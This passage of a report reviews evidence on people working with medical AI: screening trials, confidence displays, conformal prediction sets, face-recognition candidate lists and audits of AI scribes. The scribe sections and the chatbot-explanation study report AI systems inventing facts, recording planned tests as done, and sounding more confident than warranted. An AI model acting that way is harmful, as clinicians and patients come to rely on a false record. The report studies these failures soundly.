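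Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with language models playing patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than the real participants, so a developer who tested only with simulated users would have missed most of the problem. The simulated patients' scores also did not predict which scenarios real people would find difficult.

The experiment ran between August and October 2024, so its models are now old. Newer models may ask better questions, but a higher score on the full scenario wouldn't show that. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and two other models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three sometimes underestimated the urgency of dangerous cases. That study had no human users either, so it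 can't show whether the gap between model and user has narrowed.

Results for people with medical training are mixed. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026) reports a larger difference. Students with a language model got 77.5% of diagnoses right, compared with 32.4% for students without one. For one rare disease of the blood vessels, 85% of the students with the model made the correct diagnosis and none of the others did.

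Perhaps the students gained more because they knew less about these diseases and were more willing to accept the model's answer. If so, that willingness would also hurt them when the model was wrong, as it did the less experienced radiologists.

### Results from real clinics

The strongest evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from breast screening. MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to standard screening or screening with AI. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*).

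Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. The final results, published in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, cover the next two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues counted interval cancers, which are found between screenings after a normal result. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so screening with AI found more cancers without increasing the rate of false alarms.

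AusDoc's headline overstates the trial's result. The 12% reduction is the difference between 93 interval cancers and 82, which could easily be due to chance. The true effect could be anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial did establish that AI screening was not worse by more than the 20% margin set in advance, which is still impressive with so much less reading.

Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity, the share of all screening-detected and interval cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but that group had only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and sensitivity rises in either case. According to Lund University's *AI support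 in breast cancer screening*, the cancers found with AI were mostly small and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which is compatible with both possibilities. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

AI has also helped during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. In a trial of 685 patients that Sánchez cites, doctors found a precancerous growth in 54.8% of patients when software highlighted possible growths on the screen, compared with 40.4% without the software.

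PROTEUS, a trial in cardiology, was less successful. It tested software that interprets stress echocardiograms, which are ultrasound images of the heart working hard. Doctors use them to decide who needs angiography, an invasive X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. Ultromics, which developed the software, reports in *PROTEUS* that in an earlier reader study the software raised the least accurate doctors to the level of the best. The trial randomly assigned 2,341 patients at 20 UK centres to decisions made with or without the software. It failed to show that decisions made with the software were at least not much worse than those made without it.

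This doesn't show whether the software made decisions better or worse. Doctors referred only 85 patients for angiography, 61 of whom had significant disease. Another 41 patients who weren't referred had an acute heart problem or died within six months. The AUROC was 0.63 with the software and 0.55 without it, but with so few patients, the software's true effect could have been anywhere from a decrease of 0.22 to an increase of 0.39.

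Ultromics blames the low number of referrals. In a conference report by Medicom Publishers, Ross Upton, one of the researchers, said that 8% of patients were referred when the team had expected 15%, but the published count of 85 is less than 4%. The trial may have had too few referrals to detect a benefit. It also shows that a good reader study isn't enough, because the software has few chances to change what happens to a patient if doctors rarely refer anyone.

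The software looked more useful at centres that perform few of these tests, where the AUROC was 0.58 with it and 0.33 without it. But 0.33 is worse than guessing, which suggests that the number was based on very few patients.

### Should a person check every output?

Hospitals often rely on a human reviewer to catch an AI's mistakes. The pathologists who rejected all three false cancer diagnoses caught such mistakes, as did the experts who ignored false aneurysms. In the throat-tissue and fracture studies, people using the AI did better than the AI alone. In MASAI, the AI saved a lot of work, but at least one radiologist still read every mammogram.

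Other results suggest that a reviewer can make things worse. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on cases where doctors with access to it scored 76%. Bean and colleagues cite a similar study of chest X-rays, where radiologists did no better with AI than without it, and worse than the AI alone. Reviewers may also lose the skill they need. After four Polish centres began using AI in colonoscopies, experienced doctors working without it found a precancerous growth in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4%, according to Sánchez. That study compared only the three months before and after AI was introduced, so other changes may explain the drop.

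The comparison with GPT-4 was a test on gold inputs, because the model received a written case in which somebody had already collected the relevant facts. In a real consultation, somebody still has to examine the patient and decide which details matter, so the result is less damaging to doctors than it seems. The chatbots in Bean and colleagues' study scored 95% when given a complete description, but much lower when they depended on what people told them.

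Alternatively, the AI could decide some cases alone and leave the rest to people. One system for diabetic retinopathy already works without a specialist checking each result. Sánchez cites a trial of 900 people in which it had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%.

Suppose an AI is right on 99% of 600 clear cases and 80% of 400 difficult ones. Suppose also that reviewers, as in the first example, decide correctly 97% of the time when the AI is right and 45% of the time when it is wrong.

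| | Errors in clear cases | Errors in difficult cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People review everything | 21 | 54 | 75 |
| AI decides the clear cases alone | 6 | 54 | 60 |

Dividing the work produces fewer errors and saves 600 reviews. If reviewers also checked the clear cases, they would catch about 3 of the AI's 6 errors but overrule about 18 of its correct answers. If they overruled only 0.5% of its correct answers in those cases, instead of 3%, the two arrangements would be about equally accurate.

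The total also gives every error the same weight. If the 3 errors that reviewers catch are missed cancers and the 18 they add are unnecessary follow-up appointments, many patients would prefer to have the review.

The bigger problem is knowing which cases are clear. On the Philips mammography machines described earlier, the AI gave low scores to about a third of the cancers. The radiologists found all of these, but if the AI had been allowed to clear low-scoring mammograms without a radiologist, nobody would have looked at them.

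Sánchez suggests that how much AI helps depends on how easily a person can check its output. A radiologist can look at a marked spot on a mammogram in seconds, and a doctor can move the camera closer to a possible growth in the bowel, but checking a chatbot's diagnosis may take as much thought as making one. This would explain why AI has helped more in screening than in open-ended diagnosis, although no trial has tested the idea directly. It would also mean that a hospital shouldn't count on review as a safeguard if the reviewer has neither the time nor the information to reach an independent answer.

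Even a careful reviewer can't detect some faults. Doctors saw the alerts from Epic's first sepsis model one patient at a time, and they couldn't tell from a single false alarm or missed case that the model performed badly overall.

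## How the display of confidence changes decisions

Reviewers could catch more of an AI's mistakes if they knew which outputs were most likely to be wrong. Many models already calculate a probability for each possible answer, but the software may hide it or convert it into a colour or a word. Reviewers can also misunderstand the probability, even when it is accurate.

### Seven ways to display one result

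Suppose a model estimates a 30% probability that a small lung nodule is cancer. The software could display this result in at least seven ways.

| Display | Example | What the user can infer | How the user may misread it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare label | "Suspicious" | The score is above the threshold | Cancer is almost certain |
| Percentage | "Cancer risk 30%" | About 30 in 100 patients with this score have cancer, if the model is calibrated | The figure takes account of everything about this patient |
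| Coloured band | Amber | The risk lies in a range, such as 20% to 60% | Everyone in the band has the same risk |
| Words | "Possibly cancer" | The risk is neither very low nor very high | The word stands for the number the reader has in mind |
| Highlighted region | A box around the nodule | Where the model found something | The rest of the image is normal |
| Set of possible answers | "Cancer, infection or scar" | Which diagnoses remain plausible | All three are equally likely |
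| No output below a limit | A blank screen, if the limit is 40% | The score is below the limit, or the software failed | The image is normal |

A label without a score loses the most information, because scores of 30% and 99% look the same. A percentage keeps the most, but the reader has to know what it refers to. "Benign, 90% confidence" and "cancer risk 10%" can describe the same result. The first sounds reassuring, but a 10% risk of cancer would often justify another test. Some scores, such as those from Epic's sepsis model, look like percentages but aren't.

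Colour bands exaggerate small differences near a boundary and hide large ones within a band. If amber covers 20% to 60%, a rise from 59% to 61% changes the colour, but a rise from 21% to 59% doesn't. When confidence is shown in words, one doctor may take "likely" to mean 55% and another 90%.

A highlighted region shows the reader where to look but not how likely the disease is. It can also draw attention away from everything outside it. A blank screen is the most ambiguous display, because it could mean a low score, an uncertain result or a broken connection. A system that withholds uncertain results can avoid this ambiguity by displaying a message such as "no reliable result".

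In *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, Bani (2026) warns that a display can encourage automation bias if it overstates certainty or shows a suggestion too early. He recommends calibrated probabilities instead of yes-or-no prompts, marks that the pathologist can switch off, and a first reading without the AI.

### Why a calibrated probability can still mislead

Calibration describes groups of patients, so a calibrated figure can still be badly wrong for part of a group. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 30% risk of cancer, and 30 of them have it. The model is perfectly calibrated for these patients. But if 22 of the 50 smokers among them have cancer and only 8 of the 50 non-smokers do, the real risk is 44% for smokers and 16% for non-smokers.

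A doctor who knows that the patient smokes should raise the model's estimate only if the model didn't already use smoking as an input. Otherwise, the doctor would count the same risk factor twice. The doctor can't tell whether the model used smoking from a display that shows only "30%".

Doctors may also follow a percentage that is wrong. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, the simulated breast-imaging experiment mentioned earlier, 20 trainee radiologists assessed 15 written cases. Each case came with a short interpretation and the statement "AI estimated malignancy risk" followed by a percentage. The researchers planted wrong estimates that differed from the correct ones by 33 to 80 percentage points. The ten less experienced trainees made correct management decisions 77% of the time with correct estimates and 45% of the time with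 wrong ones. The ten more advanced trainees did so 91% and 89% of the time.

The trainees partly noticed when the estimate was wrong. Their median trust, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 4 for correct estimates and 2 for wrong ones. The less experienced group gave the wrong estimates a median of 3, so they had some doubts, but they often followed the estimates anyway.

Some trainees also classified the findings correctly but still chose the wrong next step. When the estimate was wrong but the trainee had chosen the right BI-RADS category, 19.4% of management decisions followed the estimate. For example, a trainee could classify a mass as suspicious and then recommend only routine screening because the displayed risk was low.

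The study says these trainees altered their decisions, but its design can't show that. Each trainee saw each case once, with the estimate already displayed, so some might have made the same mistake without it. The study also reports that the opposite combination, a wrong category with the right management, occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations, and concludes that management decisions are especially easy to influence. Its own totals contradict the 4.3% figure. Of the 150 evaluations with a wrong estimate, 93 had the right category and 101 had the right management. If 18 of the 93 had the wrong management, at most 75 evaluations had both right, so at least 26 (17%) had the right management despite a wrong category.

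The drop from 77% to 45% is therefore better evidence of harm than the 19.4%. But it comes from ten trainees reading text, and a radiologist looking at the image would have more reason to reject a wrong number.

### What readers infer from a chatbot's explanation

A language model also calculates probabilities as it produces an answer, but users normally see only the text. They have to guess from the wording how likely the answer is to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well 301 people in the United States could do this. Participants read questions from academic tests and trivia quizzes, along with the model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

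People shown the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal probabilities.

The overestimate was probably larger than it would be in ordinary use. The researchers deliberately included many questions to which the models assigned low probabilities, so the models answered only 50% to 63% correctly. People who expected the models to be as accurate as usual would have overestimated their accuracy on these questions.

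In another part of the experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and their typical length ranged from 9 words to about 100. People's confidence rose with the certainty of the wording, as it should. But it also rose with length, even though longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. A long explanation could therefore make a wrong diagnosis seem more reliable than a correct one with a short explanation.

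Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why ordinary explanations sound too certain. Developers train models partly on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer detailed answers. A model also produces the explanation after the answer, so the explanation tends to support that answer, whether or not it is right.

After the experiment, the researchers simulated matching the wording to the model's internal probability by keeping only the responses where it already did. People's estimates were noticeably better for these responses, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most participants had no specialist knowledge, so recognising a doubtful answer didn't help them find a better one. When participants rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

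This experiment used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. These models are now old, and newer ones may express uncertainty differently. The effect of length could easily persist, because it depends on how people read.

### Why better trust may not improve accuracy

An early experiment with displayed confidence scores had a similar result. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made their own prediction and then decided whether to use the AI's. Some also saw a well-calibrated confidence score, worded as a message that the AI was correct "N times out of 10" for similar people.

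When the AI's confidence was above 80%, participants who saw it chose the AI's prediction more often than those who didn't. Participants who didn't see it relied on the AI about equally at every level of confidence. Seeing the AI's confidence therefore helped people trust it at the right times, but their final predictions were no more accurate.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy think this happened because people and the AI did poorly on the same cases. To see why this matters, suppose an AI shows high confidence on 100 cases and low confidence on another 100.

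| | Right on high-confidence cases | Right on low-confidence cases | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Person alone | 80 | 55 | 135 |
| Person follows the AI only when confidence is high | 90 | 55 | 145 |

Following the AI only when its confidence is high gives a worse result than always following it, because the person is less accurate than the AI even on the low-confidence cases. If the person knew something the AI didn't and got 75 of those cases right, the same strategy would give 165 right answers, more than either the person or the AI would get alone.

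The researchers tried to create such an advantage by telling some participants the person's marital status, which one version of the AI lacked. This made no clear difference, but that version was almost as accurate as the full one, and each group had only nine people. A doctor who can examine a patient may have a much larger advantage over software that has only an image.

Explaining the prediction did not help either. In a follow-up with nine people, bars showed how much each fact, such as age or occupation, had contributed to the AI's prediction. Participants followed the AI about as often when its confidence was low as when it was high, just as they had without the bars. The group was too small to rule out a modest benefit. In a separate experiment, reported in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), AI predictions slightly increased people's confidence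 in their decisions, but adding an explanation did not measurably increase it further.

A display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In the preprint *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested software that underlines sentences describing signs of autism in children's medical notes. The software also counts these signs and suggests whether the child has autism. Twenty-one clinicians and trainees each assessed two cases with the software and two without.

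Participants' average confidence in their own decisions, on a scale from 0 to 2, was 1.33 with the software and 1.09 without it. Their accuracy was 57% with it and 67% without it. Both differences could be due to chance. Participants were no less confident when the software's suggestion was wrong (1.40) than when it was right (1.31), although their accuracy was 40% with wrong suggestions and 63% with right ones.

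The last two figures come from only ten decisions, six of which concerned the same child. By mistake, that child's notes still contained a sentence saying the child had autism. The software suggested that the child did not, and four of the six participants gave the wrong answer. Three of the six who read the same notes without the software were also wrong, so we can't tell how much the software contributed to the errors.

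The software calculated a probability for each underlined sentence but didn't display it. Instead, a slider let users choose a strict or lenient setting, which changed the underlining and could change the suggested diagnosis. Some participants found this confusing. A clinician could also adjust the slider until the software agreed with her, then treat the agreement as confirmation. Leroy and colleagues plan to add signs of uncertainty next to the underlined text.

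### How conformal prediction makes a set of answers

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a single answer. The size of the set can vary between patients, and the method guarantees how often, on average, the sets will contain the right answer. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard method, which works with any model that gives each possible answer a score.

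Suppose a hospital wants the set to contain the correct diagnosis for 90% of patients. It needs a calibration set of, say, 99 cases that have known diagnoses and were not used to train the model. For each case, the software subtracts the model's probability for the correct diagnosis from 1, so a probability of 0.8 gives a score of 0.2. A high score means the model did badly on that case.

The software sorts the 99 scores and finds the 90th smallest. If that score is 0.85, the set for each new patient includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives infection 0.55, cancer 0.30, scar tissue 0.10 and other causes 0.05, the set is "infection or cancer". If it gives infection 0.92, the set contains only infection.

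The guarantee follows from a simple argument about ranks. If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 others, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible places in the ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest, and in that case the set contains the correct diagnosis. In general,

P(the set contains the correct answer) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the error rate the hospital has chosen, here 0.10. The model's probabilities don't have to be accurate for this to hold, although worse probabilities usually produce larger sets.

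The method requires the new cases and the calibration cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't affect their joint probability. A scanner upgrade or a change in the kinds of patients can break this assumption. The software would still label its sets "90%" even if they contained the correct diagnosis much less often.

The guarantee is also an average over patients. If the sets contain the correct diagnosis for 855 of 900 ordinary patients and 45 of 100 patients with unusual anatomy, the overall figure is 90%, but the figure for the second group is 45%. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) gives the example of a 95% set containing diseases B and D, and says that the patient has one of the two with 95% probability. A doctor could easily read this as a statement about a particular patient, but the guarantee doesn't support that reading.

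*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tested conformal prediction in screening for eye disease, likewise warns that good average coverage doesn't guarantee a reliable prediction for an individual. But it also shows that the calibration step can make a large difference. Sets made directly from the models' raw probabilities contained the right answer in at most 37% of cases, and in some tests almost never. Conformal prediction brought coverage much closer to the target.

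A small calibration set makes the guarantee less useful, as *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) points out. The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets a hospital might have collected, but the hospital has only one. With 19 calibration cases, standard theory gives about a one in twelve chance that the prediction sets will contain the right answer less than 80% of the time. With 999 cases, they will usually contain it between 88% and 92% of the time.

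### What prediction sets do for users

A set can show the right answer even when the model's top choice is wrong. In *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), a study of models that classify cancers, the set contained the right category in 79.7% of the cases that the models misclassified. In one example, the set contained three breast-cancer categories, including two that differ in the level of a protein called HER2, which suggested that the patient needed another test before treatment. But a set that listed every category would score 100% on this measure without being useful, so the size of the sets also matters.

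Cresswell and colleagues tested whether conformal sets help people decide. They randomly assigned 450 people to one of three tasks: recognising objects in photographs, identifying emotions in online comments, or classifying names in sentences. A third of the people worked without help, a third saw the model's three most likely answers, and a third saw a conformal set. The three-answer lists and the conformal sets contained the right answer about equally often.

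In all three tasks, people shown conformal sets were more accurate than people shown fixed lists. In the emotion task, accuracy was 59% with conformal sets and 55% with fixed lists. The benefit was greatest when the set contained only one answer. Conformal sets were also shorter, averaging between 1.7 and 2.5 answers, so part of the benefit may have come from having fewer options.

However, in two of the three tasks the model alone was more accurate than people with either kind of help. The model identified 67% of the emotions correctly. The display didn't show which answer in the set the model rated most likely, so participants couldn't choose that one. In the third task, people did better than the model even without help.

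A larger experiment found that sets can also make decisions worse. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, asked 600 people to assign photographs to one of 1,000 categories. For ordinary photographs, people with conformal sets did no better than those who saw the model's top one or top ten answers with probabilities, and sometimes did worse. The sets helped more when the researchers had blurred the photographs or added artificial snow or frost, and the model's first choices were often wrong.

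On the hardest of these altered photographs, the sets contained between 30 and 91 answers on average. Someone labelling a photograph can search a list that long, but a doctor could hardly investigate 91 diagnoses. The altered photographs also broke the exchangeability assumption. The sets for the chosen photographs still usually contained the right answer, and they might have been less useful otherwise.

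A prediction set also leaves out information that a decision-maker may need. "Infection or cancer" looks the same whether the probability of cancer is 16% or 80%, though a doctor might act differently in the two cases. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that it is unclear how coverage relates to a decision-maker's goals. Showing a calibrated probability next to each answer would solve part of this problem.

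Health workers may still like such displays. In *Clinician-in-the-Loop Smart Home System to Detect Urinary Tract Infection Flare-Ups* (2025), 42 nurses compared plain predictions with two kinds of interval, which show a range of values. They rated the intervals made by conformal prediction as clear, trustworthy and useful, and rated simpler intervals negatively. The survey measured the nurses' preferences, not whether the intervals would improve their decisions.

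### Face-recognition candidate lists

Police face recognition also produces a list of possible answers, but usually without a guarantee that the right one is included. An investigator uploads a picture, often a frame from a security video. The software compares it with a database of photographs, gives each a similarity score and returns the highest-scoring people as candidates. If the software always returns a fixed number of candidates, it will rank somebody first even when the person in the picture isn't in the database.

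A similarity score of 0.95 is the software's rating of how alike two images are, not a 95% probability that they show the same person. That probability depends partly on the size of the database, much as the chance that a medical alert is correct depends partly on how common the disease is. Suppose one in 100,000 photographs of other people scores above a certain threshold. A search of 100,000 photographs would produce about one false candidate, and a search of 10 million would produce about 100. If each search also found the culprit, a randomly chosen candidate would have about a one in two chance of being the right person in the first search and about a one in 101 chance in the second.

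Investigators may then ask a witness to pick the suspect from several photographs. The software has already selected someone who looks like the person in the video, so a witness can easily choose the same innocent person because of that resemblance. The witness's choice is therefore not independent confirmation, although it seems to be.

This happened to Robert Williams, a Black man whom Detroit police arrested in January 2020 for stealing watches from a shop. Michigan State Police had run a frame from the shop's security video through face-recognition software, which returned his old driving-licence photograph. Their report called the result an investigative lead, not grounds for an arrest. Detectives put the photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not seen the theft in person. She chose Williams. He spent about 30 hours in custody,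 and prosecutors later dropped the case.

The warning on the report was correct and clear, but it didn't prevent the arrest. In a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit agreed that its police would not arrest people based only on face-recognition results, or on a line-up that directly followed from them. This rule is a stronger safeguard than a warning because it limits what police can do with the result, whether or not they understand the score.

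### Is it useful to show confidence at all?

These experiments give some reason to doubt that displaying confidence achieves much. It helped people judge when the AI was likely to be right, but in the income and chatbot experiments their decisions were no more accurate. Prediction sets did improve accuracy in some tasks, though often not enough to match the model alone. People may also follow a displayed number when it is wrong.

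This objection is strong when the user can only choose between the AI's answer and their own, as in most of these experiments. But doctors can often get more information. In the earlier example with 200 cases, suppose the doctor orders a further test for each of the 100 low-confidence cases, and the test gives the right answer in 95 of them. These 100 extra tests raise the total from 150 to 185 right answers, even though the doctor knows no more than the AI at the start.

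But this works only if people act on the low confidence, and some pathologists in the throat-cancer study didn't. A hospital could instead have the software send every low-confidence case to a second reader. This would still miss errors that leave the confidence unchanged, such as the CT nodule measurements that depended on an image setting.

The results so far support displaying calibrated confidence when users have information that the AI lacks, or when a low value leads to a specific action such as another test or a second reading. Otherwise, there is little reason to expect the display to make decisions more accurate.

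## How AI-written records carry errors forward

Doctors, billing staff and other software may rely on a clinical note for years, whereas most of the scores and alerts discussed so far affect one decision and are soon out of date. AI scribes now draft many of these notes from recorded consultations. If a scribe gets one sentence wrong and nobody corrects it, the error can spread to letters, bills and later notes.

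### From spoken words to the stored record

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) describe a test consultation in which a doctor suggested a thumb spica, a splint that keeps the thumb and wrist still. The doctor immediately took it back, saying "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm", and chose a wrist brace instead. One scribe's note read "Thumb spica applied", and a second scribe made much the same mistake.

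An AI scribe first records sound, which captures speech but misses a wince or a pointed finger. In TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*, the physician Rebecca Andrews notes that scribes leave out body language and hesitation. Fox and colleagues cite a simulated study of medication histories in which adding video removed almost all omissions, perhaps because a camera can capture the label on a box of tablets.

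Speech recognition then turns the sound into a transcript. Drug names are especially prone to errors. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that the stomach drug pantoprazole was transcribed as "plantenzorg", Dutch for plant care, and the heart drug nebivolol as a sentence meaning that the patient reported no fun. Those errors are obvious, but Fox and colleagues found one that is much harder to notice, in which Cetraben, a skin cream, became cetirizine, an allergy tablet.

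An accurate transcript can also contain a mistake made by someone else, such as an interpreter. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated consultations that contained 20 interpreter errors. The first scribe carried 11 of them into its notes and the second carried 12. They repeated 8 and 10, respectively, of the 10 errors made in translating the patient, but only 3 and 2 of the 10 made in translating the doctor, probably because the software had also recorded the doctor's original words.

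In the splint case, the scribe that wrote "Thumb spica applied" had received a correct transcript instead of the audio, so its error must have arisen in the third step, when the software summarised the conversation. It kept a suggestion that the doctor had withdrawn and recorded a plan as a completed treatment. Summarising can also add a false inference. One of Andrews's patients said she could try to eat more meat for protein, and the scribe recorded her as a vegetarian.

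The doctor who then reviews the draft has a good chance of catching the splint error, because she remembers choosing a brace and some of the notes contradicted themselves in the plan section. Once she signs, later readers usually have only the note, and they have much less reason to doubt it.

This case involved no real patient, so the remaining steps are hypothetical, but they could happen even if every later component worked as designed. Billing software could charge for a splint the patient never received. A referral letter could tell a hand clinic that the doctor had immobilised the thumb. The next doctor could copy the line into a new note, and an AI summary of the record could then list a thumb injury.

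Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, argue that researchers should measure this later spread, since current evaluations concentrate on the first draft.

### A census of three scribes

Fox and colleagues ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026. Of these, 57 were recordings of UK doctors with actors as patients, and 45 were simulated American consultations. The researchers wrote the other 40, and in 30 of those they included details that scribes tend to get wrong. The scribes produced 565 notes, because one product wrote two versions of almost every note.

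The researchers used AI models to find the errors. Claude Opus 5 searched each note in twelve ways and proposed 13,678 possible errors, then dropped more than half as unimportant. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each compared the remaining 5,898 with the transcript, under instructions to reject any they could defensibly reject. A third model settled disagreements. After this review, 618 errors remained, and 177 of the 565 notes (31%, with a margin of error from 27% to 36%) contained at least one.

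The 618 include many repeats, because several searches could find the same error. Fox and colleagues estimate that there were about 265 distinct ones. The six largest groups were:

| Type of error | Times found | Consultations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medicines wrong or missing | 111 | 33 | Half the prescribed dose of paracetamol |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 34 | A patient named "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand |
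| Diagnosis left out | 53 | 22 | No mention of the gastroenteritis the doctor had diagnosed |
| Invented dates | 44 | 17 | "Yesterday" replaced by a calendar date |
| Examination that never took place | 42 | 10 | Physical findings from a telephone call |
| Planned test recorded as done | 32 | 11 | An ECG that staff still had to book |

Several of these errors arose because the software filled a gap instead of leaving it blank. In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible in the recording, and the note listed an aspirin allergy. Aspirin is a standard early treatment for a heart attack, so a doctor who believed the note might withhold it. In the earlier example, software similarly replaced a missing lactate result with a normal value.

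The test may have exaggerated how often the scribes invent names and dates, because they had no patient record to consult. Leaving out those two kinds of error, 25% of notes contained some other error. The scenarios that the researchers wrote did not inflate the result, since excluding them would raise the rate from 31% to about 37%.

The three products had errors in 21%, 40% and 42% of their notes. The product with the lowest rate received transcripts instead of audio, so it skipped a step where the others could make errors. Its lower rate can't show that it is the better product, and Fox and colleagues decline to rank the three. The researchers work for a company that sells tools for evaluating AI, but they have published their method and all 618 findings.

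### How the reviewer's instructions change the count

In the most useful part of the census, Fox and colleagues took 115 of the notes, with 1,295 possible errors, and compared how many were kept under different rules. For the lenient rule, they asked Claude Opus 5 to keep any that a reasonable reviewer would want to correct before the note entered the record.

| Reviewer and rule | Possible errors upheld | Notes with an error |
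|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9% | 28% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 18% | 55% |
| Both, with a third model to settle disagreements | 10% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79% | 97% |

The same notes can have an error rate of 28% or 97%, depending on what the reviewer counts as an error. Adding a second model and a tiebreaker made almost no difference compared with changing the instructions. A hospital that receives error rates from two vendors can't compare them unless the same reviewers applied the same rule to both.

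Two doctors, one of them a co-author, checked samples without knowing what the models had decided. They upheld 32 of 33 errors the models had accepted. They also judged all 13 of the rejected errors they saw to be genuine, which suggests that the strict rule is too strict. But the doctors agreed with 45 of the 46 suggestions, so they may have tended to accept whatever they were asked to check.

The strict rule also changed which errors the census found. Omissions made up 23% of its errors, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier studies that used human reviewers. The models confirmed 25% of possible fabrications but only 6% of possible omissions. A model can check a possible fabrication against the transcript, but to confirm an omission it must also judge whether the missing fact belonged in the note. The models also rejected some omissions because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note, even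 if a doctor might not look there. The low share of omissions is therefore weak evidence that scribes rarely leave things out, although the census is good evidence that they invent things.

### Ontario's approved scribes

Ontario tested AI scribes before offering them to doctors through a public contract, and all 20 products it approved had made errors in the test, according to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). Supply Ontario, the provincial purchasing agency, gave every vendor the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals checked the resulting notes.

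Twelve of the 20 products recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine invented information, such as a blood test that nobody had mentioned or the statement "no masses found". Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two recordings, and six did so in both.

These figures give the share of products that made an error, not the share of notes that contained one. The test used only two recordings, so all twelve products could have got the same difficult drug name wrong, and the results can't show how often each would make such an error in a clinic. A communiqué from the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, understates the omission figure as 30% by counting only the six products that missed details in both recordings. Counting every product that missed details in at least one recording gives 85%.

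The accuracy of the notes had little influence on which products Ontario approved. It was worth 20 of 530 points (4%), while a business presence in Ontario was worth 159 (30%). The clinical format, which included handling several speakers, was worth another 47. Vendors needed 371 points in total, with no minimum for accuracy, so a product could score zero for accuracy and still pass. The approved products averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy.

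Supply Ontario rejected the Auditor General's recommendation to give accuracy, security and bias more weight, arguing that mandatory requirements also covered them. But at that stage vendors only had to declare that they met those requirements. The agency did agree to set minimum scores in future.

The test may also have made the products look better than they were. Vendors produced the notes on their own premises and signed a statement that they had not edited them, but they could have run each recording several times and submitted the best note. On the other hand, the results apply to products available up to summer 2025, and participants quoted by the C.D. Howe Institute point out that scribes are changing quickly.

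### Scribes compared with people

An error rate for AI scribes means little without an error rate for the human-written notes they replace. In the largest comparison that Fox and colleagues cite, Reddy and colleagues had 11 AI scribes and 18 people write up five standard primary-care cases. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them, and the human notes scored higher on every measure. TechTarget reports that the AI scribes were less consistent than people when the recordings contained background noise, speech muffled by masks or non-native English.

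The raters used a version of a questionnaire called PDQI-9, which can be unreliable. In an older study of 220 emergency-department notes, two ratings of the same note were almost unrelated. Random disagreement like this would normally hide a difference, so it probably doesn't explain why people did better on every measure, but it makes the size of the difference uncertain. The human writers also worked from recordings, whereas a doctor in a clinic has to look after the patient at the same time.

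General ratings can also miss individual errors. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six products and rated all their notes good or excellent, although every product omitted something.

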